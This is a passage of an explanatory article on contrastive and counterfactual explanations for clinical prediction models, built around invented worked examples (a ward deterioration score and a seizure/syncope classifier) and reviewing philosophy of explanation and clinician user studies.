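# Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanations for Clinical Predictions

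## What a predicted probability leaves unanswered

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a diagnosis or future event. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) works through a typical one, which uses eight facts about a patient who has just had a heart attack to estimate the probability of death within 30 days. Other models estimate the chance that a cancer will return or that a hospital patient will soon get much worse. Many are equations short enough to print on a card, but developers increasingly use machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from past records. Those rules can be too long for anyone to read. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 66% of physicians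 used some form of machine learning in late 2024.

A clinician usually sees only the model's output, a percentage and perhaps an alarm. Two forms of explanation aim to supply more. A contrastive explanation says why the model predicted one outcome rather than another, citing only what separates the two. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the patient's data for which the model would have given a different output. To judge either, it helps to know what the percentage lacks, which a small example can show.

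### A patient at 60%

Suppose a hospital runs a model that predicts whether a ward patient will deteriorate within the next day:

log-odds = −9.0 + 0.5 × lactate + 0.15 × respiratory rate + 0.04 × age

Every number in the model is invented, and it is not suitable for real patients. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and in several other circumstances; a healthy adult at rest has less than about 2 millimoles per litre. The patient is 80, breathes 28 times a minute (12 to 20 is usual) and has a lactate of 4.0. Lactate contributes 2.0 to the score, breathing rate 4.2 and age 3.2. Subtracting 9.0 from the total of 9.4 gives a score of 0.4.

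The score is on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 when the probability is 50%, positive when the probability is higher, and negative when it is lower. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts a score back to a probability, so a score of 0.4 becomes 60%. Many models add up evidence on the log-odds scale because a sum can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. An extra unit of lactate always adds 0.5 to the score, but its effect on the risk depends on the patient's starting risk. It raises one patient's risk from 2.4% to 3.9% and another's from 47.5% to 60%.

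The hospital has also chosen an alert threshold, the predicted risk above which the system warns or a clinician should act. Here it is 30%, or −0.85 in log-odds. This patient's log-odds are 1.25 above that, so the alarm goes off. The 30% reflects a judgement about how many unneeded visits are acceptable, not a fact about illness. Among ten patients at exactly 30%, about three will deteriorate if the model's probabilities are accurate, so staff who respond at that level accept about seven unneeded visits for every three needed ones.

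### What the number leaves out

A doctor who responds to a high-risk alarm still does not know why the predicted risk is so high, what it is being compared with, how certain the prediction is, or when the model is wrong about similar patients.

A predicted probability does not show why the alarm went off. A 40-year-old with a lactate of 7.2 and the same breathing rate as the 80-year-old also scores 0.4 and sets off the alarm at 60%. Age contributes a good part of the 80-year-old's score, while the 40-year-old's comes mostly from a lactate that would worry an intensive care doctor even without the model. The two patients may need quite different care despite having the same predicted probability.

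A doctor can read a three-term formula and see how it produces a prediction. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* calls such models intrinsically interpretable. A neural network is not, so it needs an explanation added after training, called a post-hoc explanation. This explanation can describe the model in general or its prediction for a single patient, and a doctor at the bedside needs the second kind.

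The usual kind of explanation is attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for intensive care patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), found explanations in 64 studies, mostly attributions or rankings of inputs. Most of these explanations described the model as a whole, and few studies showed how an explanation would change what a clinician did.

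Attributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and a baseline score, so someone has to choose the baseline. The table shows the invented patient's attributions under two baselines. Each entry is the input's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the baseline value, so the first lactate entry is 0.5 × (4.0 − 1.0).

| | Patient's value | Baseline: a well 60-year-old (lactate 1.0, rate 16) | Baseline: a sicker 70-year-old (lactate 2.5, rate 24) |
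|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | | −3.7 (2% risk) | −1.35 (21% risk) |
| Lactate | 4.0 | +1.5 | +0.75 |
| Respiratory rate | 28 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| Age | 80 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Patient's score | | 0.4 (60% risk) | 0.4 (60% risk) |

Both columns describe the formula correctly, but the main reason for the alarm is the breathing rate with the healthy baseline and lactate with the sicker one. SHAP, the most popular attribution method, uses a whole group of patients as its baseline. For a formula that only adds, the arithmetic is the same, with the group's averages in place of one person's values. Real displays also leave out some of the attributions. *HepDecide*, a 2026 prototype for liver disease, shows the five largest for each patient, and in its three models the top five inputs made up between 58% and 73% of the total.

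An attribution contains a comparison, but the developer chose it, and the doctor may have a different one in mind. Suppose that yesterday the patient had the same lactate, breathed 18 times a minute and scored 25%. If the doctor asks why the alarm went off today and not yesterday, the explanation should mention only the breathing rate, because nothing else changed. But both columns of the table also attribute part of the score to lactate and age.

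Riley and colleagues point out that nobody can observe an individual's probability, only whether the event happened. The 60% means that of 100 people with this lactate, breathing rate and age, about 60 would deteriorate. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* makes the same point about an 11% ten-year risk of heart disease, which refers to 11 in 100 people with the same risk factors and is not one patient's own chance. Even the group figure is accurate only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. When Riley and colleagues applied their heart attack formula to 38,642 patients outside the data that produced it, predictions up to about 15% matched the deaths well, but predictions above 20% were too high. A doctor who saw 60% from that formula would have good reason to assume the true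 risk was lower, but couldn't tell this from the percentage alone.

A model that performs well across a group can still give unreliable predictions for individuals. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* examined predictions of cardiovascular disease in English primary care. Individuals' predicted risks shifted considerably with the choice of variables, the handling of missing data and whether the model allowed for changes in disease rates over time. The usual measures of overall performance did not detect these shifts. If the results are scaled up to England, 3.8 million patients could be misclassified for treatment with statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, depending on which model their doctor used.

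Some of the model's errors are foreseeable. A major epileptic seizure briefly raises lactate and breathing rate, and both then usually settle on their own. An 80-year-old seen just after a seizure could easily have a lactate of 4.0 and a breathing rate of 28. The formula has no term for seizures, so it returns 60%, and an attribution would correctly trace the high score to lactate and breathing rate.

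### DARPA's six questions

These gaps also arise outside medicine, and the best-known list of them comes from the US military. In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). The call described the intended user as someone who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations and so needs to understand the reasons for them. Its examples were an intelligence analyst and a test operator of autonomous machines.

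The day after the call came out, the programme's manager briefed would-be applicants with slides titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), which listed six questions such a user has. The first two were "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" The others were about success, failure ("When do you fail?"), when to trust the system, and how to correct its errors. The first five cover everything the doctor with the 60% patient was missing, and the last is a job for the people who maintain the model.

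An explanation can answer the opening question and leave the second unanswered. A later set of slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), put a bare output, "This is a cat (p = .93)", beside the same six questions. In the slides' improved version, the system would also give its reasons: fur, whiskers and claws. Dogs have these too, so the reasons support "cat" but don't explain why the answer was not "dog", which is the second question on the slide.

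The 2017 slides listed medicine as one of several fields that would need explanations, but DARPA did not test the programme there. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that work began in May 2017 on two kinds of problem, analysing multimedia data and controlling autonomous systems. The six questions are a sensible list of what a user might need, but finding out what clinicians do need required asking them.

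### What clinicians asked for

Some doctors distrust a bare risk figure even when a simple rule produces it. In *Barriers to apply cardiovascular prediction rules in primary care*, a postal survey, 263 doctors rarely or never used such rules, and 58% of them gave as a reason that a single risk value ignores the patient's complex situation. (Half also said they could estimate the risk correctly without a rule, so better explanations would not have won all of them over.)

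*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) was among the first studies to ask clinicians, before a hospital had installed the model, what an explanation should contain. The researchers interviewed ten clinicians at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Half were still in specialist training. They described a hypothetical alert and asked how the clinician would check it and what else they would want to know. In the intensive care version, a model warns of an imminent cardiac arrest that the clinician had not suspected. In the emergency version, a patient who looks generally well gets a high-risk score.

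All ten clinicians wanted to know which clinical features drove the prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement. One senior emergency doctor said of an unexplained difference between the model's output and protocol, "we are going to be nervous". Clinicians also wanted a certainty score, and suggested that the system show only predictions with a high score, since staff were already tired of alarms. They wanted to know the model's limitations too, for instance that it lacked part of a patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if the reason for its errors was clear.

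The clinicians did not ask for contrastive explanations. Tonekaboni and colleagues judged counterfactual explanations unhelpful in intensive care when there is very little time to act, because they add to the mental load. That judgement deserves weight, but the study was small, took place at a single children's hospital, and mostly interviewed people who already knew something about machine learning. The printed follow-up questions covered confidence scores, influential measurements and similar patients, but not alternative outcomes. The lack of requests for contrast is therefore weak evidence that clinicians have no use for it. If anything, the imaginary alarms suggest that they would use it, because a doctor who sees a high-risk score for an apparently well patient will want to know why the score is high rather than low.

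Later interviews suggest that clinicians do not always want an explanation. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses a prototype that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Six wanted to see the level of certainty and the potential for bias. Six trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation, and people needed explanations less as they grew used to a tool. However, the prediction was correct in every scenario, so the study did not test how clinicians respond to an explanation that accompanies a false alarm. Most of the clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, who discussed software that reads heart tracings, had no particular wish to know how an algorithm reached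 its answer as long as high accuracy was guaranteed, but a doctor looking at one patient's predicted probability has no such guarantee.

An explanation that accompanies the 60% should therefore do three things. It should name the alternative it compares the prediction with, whether a risk below 30%, yesterday's 25% or a different diagnosis, and give only what separates the two. It should state how far the figure can be trusted for a patient like this one. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) found eight physicians unwilling to use explanations that lacked such information. It should also name the conditions under which the model fails, such as a recent seizure. Clinicians explicitly asked for reliability and failure conditions. The case for contrast rests more on DARPA's second question and on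 examples like the cat, and a contrastive explanation first requires choosing an alternative.

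## Choosing the comparison: why this outcome rather than which other

Philosophers call the outcome that happened the fact, and the alternative it is compared with the foil. One fact can have many foils, and an explanation that works for one foil may fail for another. Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* shows this with the question of why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a paralysis with dementia that syphilis can cause years after infection.

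### Smith, Jones and paresis

If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones never had the disease, Smith's syphilis explains why he developed paresis and Jones did not. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it no longer explains why only he developed it, so the explanation must involve some other difference between them.

Under Lipton's difference condition, explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. The idea comes from John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which finds a cause by comparing two cases that are alike except in one circumstance and in the effect. Mill used the comparison to find unknown causes, while Lipton uses it to choose which known cause to cite. If India has a famine, a drought may explain why it came this year rather than last year. The drought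 does not explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not, but the Indian government's failure to store food may.

Lipton rejects the exclusion model, which explains why P happened rather than Q by explaining P and then pointing out that P ruled out Q. Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones, yet we can still ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. The model also fails when P does rule out Q. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, and Johnson and Williams run well in thin air but Christie does not. The altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie, but not why Johnson beat Williams. On the exclusion model it would explain both, because it helps explain Johnson's win and only one runner can win.

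The philosopher David Lewis proposed explaining why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton objects that the invitation would still meet this test if Oxford had invited him too, though it would then not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The same problem would arise on a ward if two patients in neighbouring beds both had a lactate of 4.0 and the alarm went off for only one of them. That patient's lactate could not have set off the neighbour's alarm, so it counts as an explanation on Lewis's account. It fails Lipton's condition because the neighbour's lactate is just as high.

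People who ask why Smith rather than Jones has paresis may have little interest in Jones. Lipton argues that Jones often stands in for a Smith who stayed well, and that the real question is what would have been different in Smith's past if he had not had paresis. That question alone is too vague to answer, since Smith could have avoided paresis in many ways. Naming Jones narrows it by holding fixed everything the two men have in common, including things the questioner doesn't know about, so that only their differences remain as possible explanations.

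Lipton's example of a car that belches black smoke shows the practical use of choosing a comparison. A complete list of the causes of the smoke would include many things the engine needs to run, and removing one of them might stop the car. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally leads to the fault.

One problem Lipton leaves open is what to say when fact and foil differ in several ways that have opposite effects. This is easier when a formula produces the prediction. Suppose the 80-year-old's breathing rate rose overnight from 18 to 28 while the lactate fell from 5.0 to 4.0. In the invented ward model, the faster breathing added 1.5 to the log-odds and the lower lactate subtracted 0.5. These two contributions fully explain the change in the model's output, but not why the patient is breathing faster, which is a separate question about the patient's body.

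### Miller's version for AI systems

Tim Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) turned Lipton's condition into a definition that a program could apply. Miller starts from a structural model, a set of variables with a rule for each that computes its value from the others. An ordinary cause is, roughly, a value that, if changed while everything else stayed the same, would have prevented the outcome. A contrastive cause pairs the value a variable had with the value it would need to have to help produce the foil. The definition excludes variables with the same value in both cases.

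Miller's example is a program that identifies insects and spiders. A bee and a fly both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, so none of these features can explain why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly". The explanation is that a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. Someone who knows only the number of wings can give a good answer to that question, but could not say why the program answered "bee" in the first place.

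Miller also separates two easily confused kinds of question. "Why 60% rather than under 30%?" compares the real output with an imagined one for the same patient, while "Why 60% today but 25% yesterday?" compares two outputs that both occurred. In a "but" question, the model may have changed between the two outputs. If the hospital installed a retrained version overnight, the prediction could have risen even if the patient's condition stayed the same.

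Some foils are outcomes the model cannot predict, and Miller advises saying so. A doctor who asks why the ward model predicted deterioration rather than a seizure should learn that the model does not predict seizures, because any list of differences would be misleading.

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, show that Miller's definition has faults that come from the older definition of explanation it builds on. In one standard example, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, and the older definition yields no explanation of the fire. In other examples, its explanations include irrelevant facts. McAreavey and Liu offer two corrected versions that keep Miller's core idea, including the rule that an explanation leaves out shared values.

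### Does every "why" contain a "rather than"?

Contrastivist philosophers hold that every explanation has a foil, even when nobody mentions one. Shan reviews the dispute in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, using the question "Why did this sample of copper burn green?" This could mean why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned rather than not burning, or why this sample burned green rather than another, and each version needs its own answer.

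Michael Strevens objects to reading a plain "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" because only the longer question requires an explanation of why not-P failed to occur. Contrastivists can reply that the unstated foil may be a particular alternative instead of not-P. When someone asks why a flame is green, for example, the foil could be a yellow flame. Paul Markwick answers that a person may want to know what makes the flame green without wondering about any other colour. The contrastivist could then read the question as "why green rather than not green?", but Victor Gijsbers calls that an ad hoc move to save the theory, and Strevens's objection would apply again.

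Shan concludes that neither side has proved its case. Petri Ylikoski makes a weaker claim, that people can analyse any explanation as contrastive and that doing so is fruitful, and this is enough for clinical purposes. Some clinicians do ask Markwick's kind of question. Those Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed wanted to know which features drove a prediction, and did not name an alternative. But the usual answer, feature attributions, depends on a baseline, so it is still contrastive.

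### Six foils a clinician may have in mind

The table applies six possible foils to the 80-year-old with a lactate of 4.0, a breathing rate of 28 and a predicted risk of 60%. The protocol, the typical patient and the formula are all invented.

| Foil | The clinician's question | What separates fact and foil |
|---|---|---|
| Another diagnosis | Why sepsis rather than heart failure? | No answer is possible, because this model predicts deterioration and does not choose between diagnoses |
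| A risk below the alert threshold | Why did the alarm go off at all? | 1.25 in log-odds; a breathing rate of 19 would have given 28% and no alarm |
| The same patient yesterday | Why now? | The breathing rate rose from 18 to 28 |
| A typical patient | What is unusual about this one? | Compared with an 80-year-old with a lactate of 1.5 and a rate of 18 (9% risk): lactate and breathing rate, but not age |
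| The standard of care | Why a warning when our protocol gives none? | The protocol calls a doctor at 30 breaths a minute and ignores lactate and age, which the model counts |
| The clinician's own expectation | I thought this patient was fine. What did I miss? | For a doctor who has not seen the blood result, the lactate; for one who knows of a recent seizure, nothing, since the model has no term for seizures |

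Another diagnosis is the natural foil when the choice of treatment depends on which disease the patient has. The comparison works best when the two diagnoses are similar. Miller notes that people are more likely to ask why a bird is a crow rather than a magpie than why it is a crow rather than an emu. A doctor is similarly unlikely to need help distinguishing diagnoses as different as pneumonia and a broken wrist. This kind of comparison requires a model that scores several diagnoses.

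The alert threshold can serve as the comparison for any model that raises alarms, and it matters because someone has to act when a patient's predicted risk crosses it. But if the threshold is 30%, patients at 31% and 29% get different responses, though there may be no medical difference between them worth explaining.

A patient's record from the previous day is a strong choice of comparison when the patient's state has changed. Age, history and long-standing illnesses stay the same, and neither record is hypothetical. This comparison is useless for a patient who has been equally ill for three days or who has just arrived.

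Comparing a patient with a typical one suits a doctor who has never met the patient. Miller describes Germund Hesslow's argument about a barn fire, which people blame on a dropped cigarette rather than on oxygen because other barns also contain oxygen and do not burn. The difficulty is deciding which patients count as normal. Age helps explain an alarm for an 80-year-old when the comparison is with healthy 60-year-olds, but not when it is with other 80-year-olds.

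The standard of care has the advantage of being written down. The clinician's own expectation is unrecorded and varies between clinicians, but it is probably the foil that matters most often. Miller's survey of earlier research found that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and the foil is what they had expected. An explanation that uses this foil addresses what the clinician doesn't know and leaves out what is obvious.

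### Finding out which one the clinician means

The most direct way to learn which comparison a doctor wants is to ask, or to put a short menu next to the prediction, but this takes time that a doctor on a busy ward may not have. Often the wording of the question is enough, since "why now?" suggests a comparison with yesterday and "why him?" a comparison with other patients. If the notes already contain a provisional diagnosis that differs from the model's, that diagnosis is a reasonable guess at the foil. The explanation should name the foil in its first line ("compared with yesterday") so that a wrong guess is easy to spot.

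Developers can also show clinicians a surprising output before the system goes live and record their questions. Jacobs, He and colleagues did something close to this in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (2021). They interviewed primary care clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, ten in the first round and eight in the second, with four taking part in both. The prototype estimated how likely a patient was to stop treatment early and marked drugs as favourable or unfavourable for that patient.

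The first version of the tool included charts of the features behind each prediction. Clinicians found the charts unnecessary for deciding on care and poorly suited to short appointments, and one said the features felt "a little random". They preferred to decide once whether to trust the tool, based on trials and colleagues' experience, rather than judge it again with each prediction. The second version therefore replaced the charts with a link to information about the model's validation and let clinicians compare the drugs side by side.

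Clinicians wanted more detail when an output surprised them. The second prototype gave a high risk of dropping out to a patient who struck one clinician as ordinary, middle-aged and healthy. That clinician expected such a score for someone with bipolar disorder or a drug problem, and wondered "who is on the lower end of dropout?", which is a request for a comparison with other patients. Another asked whether the cause was side effects or a drug that did not work. That question contrasts two causes, and a list of correlated features would not answer it. Recommendations that departed from clinical knowledge or guidelines confused participants, who would often abandon them.

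Jacobs and colleagues propose explanations that appear on demand and show how and why the model's output differs from existing guidelines. Guidelines are a practical foil because a program can store them. For antidepressants, however, the model's choice would often have to be compared with a whole group of drugs. The Canadian guidelines they describe sort 25 antidepressants into first-, second- and third-line treatments, and such guidelines give little help in choosing among them. An explanation could say why the model favours a third-line drug over the first-line ones, but it could not name a single standard drug that the model rejected. Jacobs and colleagues did not build such an explanation or measure whether it led to better prescriptions.

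### Predicting the human's choice

A system can also estimate what its user would have decided and use that as the foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this online in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. The 628 participants were American adults from a crowdsourcing site, not clinicians, and they chose the best of seven forms of exercise for a fictional person. The researchers designed the task to resemble a choice of treatment, with goals, physical limits and preferences to weigh. One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes exercising indoors in a group.

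To predict the likely human choice, the researchers had 20 other crowdworkers make 100 choices without help. They used these choices to train a simple model that weighted intensity, goals and preferences as ordinary people seemed to. A second model had the same structure but took its weights from an exercise scientist's rankings, and its choices served as the correct answers. For Natalie, the expert model chose Pilates and the model trained on crowdworkers chose resistance training.

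The program then compared the two exercises using the expert's weights and kept only the points where they differed. GPT-4, a language model, wrote a short text from the result, explaining that although resistance training may build more muscle, Pilates does more for flexibility. The ordinary explanation, which the researchers call unilateral, listed everything in favour of Pilates, including that it is low-intensity and done indoors and in groups.

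Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The AI's suggestion was deliberately wrong on four of the 14. The researchers measured skill by participants' scores on the last five questions, adjusted for how well they had done on the first five.

| Condition | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
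| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer, given first | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice learned more than those who saw ordinary explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but the difference between 47% and 39% is less than half a question on a five-question test. While the AI was helping, their accuracy was 56% against 58%, a difference well within chance. Asking people for their own answer first gave the system the exact foil, but it did not do significantly better than the ordinary explanation. It also left participants feeling less competent and less free to choose than the predicted foil did. That counts against making clinicians state their view before every explanation.

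The evidence that a well-chosen foil beats a random one is weaker. The gap between the predicted and the random foil, 47% against 41%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise was a fairly sensible option, which would not be true of a random drug. Their predicted foil also differed from the expert model's second choice, the foil that many existing methods use, in 35% to 40% of cases. A system that compares its top diagnosis with its second may therefore often explain a comparison that the doctor did not have in mind.

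Participants followed the AI's wrong suggestions more than half the time, whether or not the explanation was contrastive. The study's design may have contributed. When the AI was wrong, the foil was an even worse exercise, so the explanation gave persuasive reasons to choose the better of two wrong answers. The same could happen in a hospital if the patient has neither the condition the model diagnosed nor the foil.

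The comparison with no AI also calls for some caution, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% from the groups that had AI help and do not describe a similar rule for the group without it. This does not affect the comparisons among the AI groups. The study tested learning only within the same session, and Buçinca and colleagues say they do not know whether experts would learn about their own field from an AI.

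### Studies where contrast did not help

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 lay people to rank six types of explanation for an AI decision. Three were contrastive, comparing the person with someone who had the opposite result, with their own earlier self, or with a hypothetical version of themselves. Each participant read one of six scenarios. In two, an AI tool assessed the participant's health, either dismissing dizziness and chest pain as temporary or warning of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Contrastive explanations were not the most preferred or the most understandable overall, and rankings varied with the person and the situation. Participants imagined themselves as patients rather than making a diagnosis, so the results are better evidence of what people like to read than of what helps a doctor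 decide.

In a small preliminary study, Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (*Are Contrastive Explanations Useful?*, 2021) asked participants to change a rejected loan application as little as possible so that the model would accept it. Of the 60 who saw three counterfactuals (altered applications that the model would have accepted), 39 succeeded, compared with 40 of the 60 who saw only the application. Most people already knew that a higher income and a better credit grade would help.

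The counterfactuals did show people how far to go. Those who saw them made changes that ended up close to the model's cut-off, while the others tended to overshoot. Clinicians also already know that a lower lactate is better, so if this result carries over to medicine, a comparison with the alert threshold would mostly teach them how much lower the lactate would have to be to avoid an alert.

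## Explaining why one diagnosis was predicted rather than another

The invented ward model estimates a single risk, so it cannot help a doctor decide whether a patient has sepsis or heart failure. A model that scores each diagnosis separately can help, because subtracting one score from the other gives the margin between the two diagnoses. If the model adds up its evidence, subtracting a finding's contribution to one score from its contribution to the other gives that finding's share of the margin. Neural networks that read images do not add up findings in this way, but some recent work rebuilds part of the network so that it does.

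### A collapse with three possible causes

Suppose someone collapses and is unconscious for a minute, and a model scores three possible causes: an epileptic seizure, syncope (a faint caused by a brief drop in blood flow to the brain) and a psychogenic seizure, which looks like an epileptic one but has a psychological cause. A witness saw jerking limbs and open eyes, and the doctor finds a bitten tongue.

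| Finding | Seizure | Syncope | Psychogenic seizure | Seizure minus syncope | Seizure minus psychogenic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerking | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Bitten tongue | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Open eyes | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The model converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. Seizure gets 94% and the other two just under 3% each. A margin is also a log-odds, so a margin of 3.5 means that the model assigns an epileptic seizure about 33 times the probability of either alternative.

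The two margins are equal, but they come from different findings. Jerking and the tongue separate seizure from syncope, while the tongue and the open eyes separate seizure from psychogenic seizure. An ordinary attribution for "seizure" shows only the first column, so it puts jerking at the top whichever alternative the doctor is considering. A doctor who suspects a psychogenic seizure would then see jerking as the main reason for the diagnosis, even though the model counts it just as heavily towards a psychogenic seizure.

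The first column has another defect. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) shows that softmax probabilities stay the same if every class's score rises or falls by the same amount. A developer could therefore subtract 2.0 from all three entries for jerking, making them 0, −2.0 and 0. Every patient's probabilities would stay the same, but the seizure column would now show jerking as irrelevant. The last two columns would not change, because the shift cancels out in the subtraction. This is a good reason to show margins even to a doctor who hasn't named an alternative.

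The margin also has a long-standing statistical reading. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) builds its explanations on the weight of evidence, which comes from a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

log-odds of A against B after the findings = log-odds before the findings + weight of evidence

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of how many times more probable the findings are under A than under B. The collapse table has no "before" term, which assumes that the clinic sees all three conditions equally often. If syncope were four times as common there as epileptic seizures, it would need a starting score of about 1.4. With the same findings, the margin over syncope would fall to 2.1 and the probability of seizure to 87%. An explanation should list this starting score separately because it describes the clinic, not the patient.

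The split is faithful, meaning it describes what the model computed, but it cannot show whether the weights are medically right. Many people who faint also jerk for a few seconds, so a real model that gave jerking no weight for syncope would be wrong. A faithful table would reproduce that error for the doctor reading it.

Researchers test whether an explanation method gives different answers for different classes. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, they usually compare the explanation for the most likely class with the one for the least likely class or a randomly chosen class, and treat less overlap as better. This test seems too easy for medicine. A method could pass it by giving different explanations for an epileptic seizure and a sprained ankle, yet still list jerking as the main reason for predicting an epileptic seizure rather than a psychogenic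 one, even though jerking can occur in both.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) leaves the choice of diagnosis to the user. Its web tool for skin cancer takes a magnified photograph of a skin lesion and lists the image's evidence for and against the diagnosis the user selects, measured as weight of evidence.

### The ward patient against yesterday and against a typical patient

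A model with a single outcome can still give a contrastive explanation, but it has to compare two records. For example, an 80-year-old has a lactate of 4.0, a breathing rate of 28 and a predicted risk of 60%. That record can be compared with the same patient's record from yesterday, when the lactate was 2.0, the breathing rate was 20 and the predicted risk was 14%. It can also be compared with the record of a typical patient, here a 60-year-old with a lactate of 1.5, a breathing rate of 18 and a predicted risk of 4%.

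| Share of the gap, in log-odds | Against yesterday | Against the typical patient |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Respiratory rate | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Age | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total gap | 2.2 | 3.55 |

Age makes up more than a fifth of the gap from the typical patient and none of the gap from yesterday.

These shares are simple to compute because the formula adds a separate term for each measurement. Suppose it also added 0.6 whenever lactate is above 3 and the breathing rate is above 24. The gap from yesterday would then be 2.8, with no obvious way to divide the extra 0.6. Changing yesterday's lactate to today's value first gives lactate a share of 1.0 and breathing 1.8. Changing the breathing rate first gives lactate 1.6 and breathing 1.2. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, average the shares over all possible orders. Here they are 1.3 for lactate and 1.5 for breathing. For any model,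 they add up to the gap.

SHAP usually compares a patient's prediction with the average prediction, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that there may be no case with that average prediction. On a ward with nine patients at 5% risk and one at 80%, the average is 12.5%, a risk that no patient has. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately to suit the question. The calculation also works with a single reference individual, as *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) describes, so the patient's record from yesterday could serve as the reference.

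Comparisons over time need some care when the model uses a continuous stream of measurements. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) found that attributions for predictions five minutes apart differed markedly, although the patients were already in circulatory failure and their condition should hardly have changed. If a hospital explained a rise in risk by subtracting yesterday's attributions from today's, some of the difference could be due to this instability. Using yesterday's record as the reference at least gives one set of numbers that adds up to the change in risk. *DynSurvX* (2026) develops attributions over time for models that predict how long it will be until an event such as death. In its tests, the importance it assigned to each factor agreed with the theoretical importance to varying degrees.

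### Findings that matter because they are absent

Splitting a margin can miss the importance of a finding that the patient does not have. Suppose the collapse model also had a term for turning pale beforehand, which added 4.0 to the score for syncope and nothing to the other two. This patient did not turn pale, so the term adds 0 to every score and would look unimportant in the table. But if the patient had turned pale, syncope would have scored 5.0, more than seizure. Doctors call an absence like this a pertinent negative, and they record it because it counts against a competing diagnosis.

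Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, turned this habit into an algorithm for neural networks. A pertinent positive, in their definition, is a smallest set of features that is enough by itself for the model to give the same answer. A pertinent negative is a smallest set that has to stay absent for the answer to hold. Their medical example is a patient with cough, cold and fever but no sputum or chills, who probably has flu rather than pneumonia. (Real flu often does cause chills, but the example shows the form.)

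In the collapse example, the pertinent positive is the bitten tongue alone, which gives seizure a score of 1.5 and the other diagnoses 0. Jerking alone leaves seizure tied with psychogenic seizure at 2.0, and open eyes alone leave it tied with syncope at 1.0. The bitten tongue ranked second in the ordinary attribution.

A neural network has no table to read this from, so the algorithm has to search. To find a pertinent negative, it looks for the addition to the input that makes this sum as small as possible:

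c × (margin of the original class over its closest rival) + β × (total size of the addition) + (sum of its squared changes) + γ × (distance from a realistic input)

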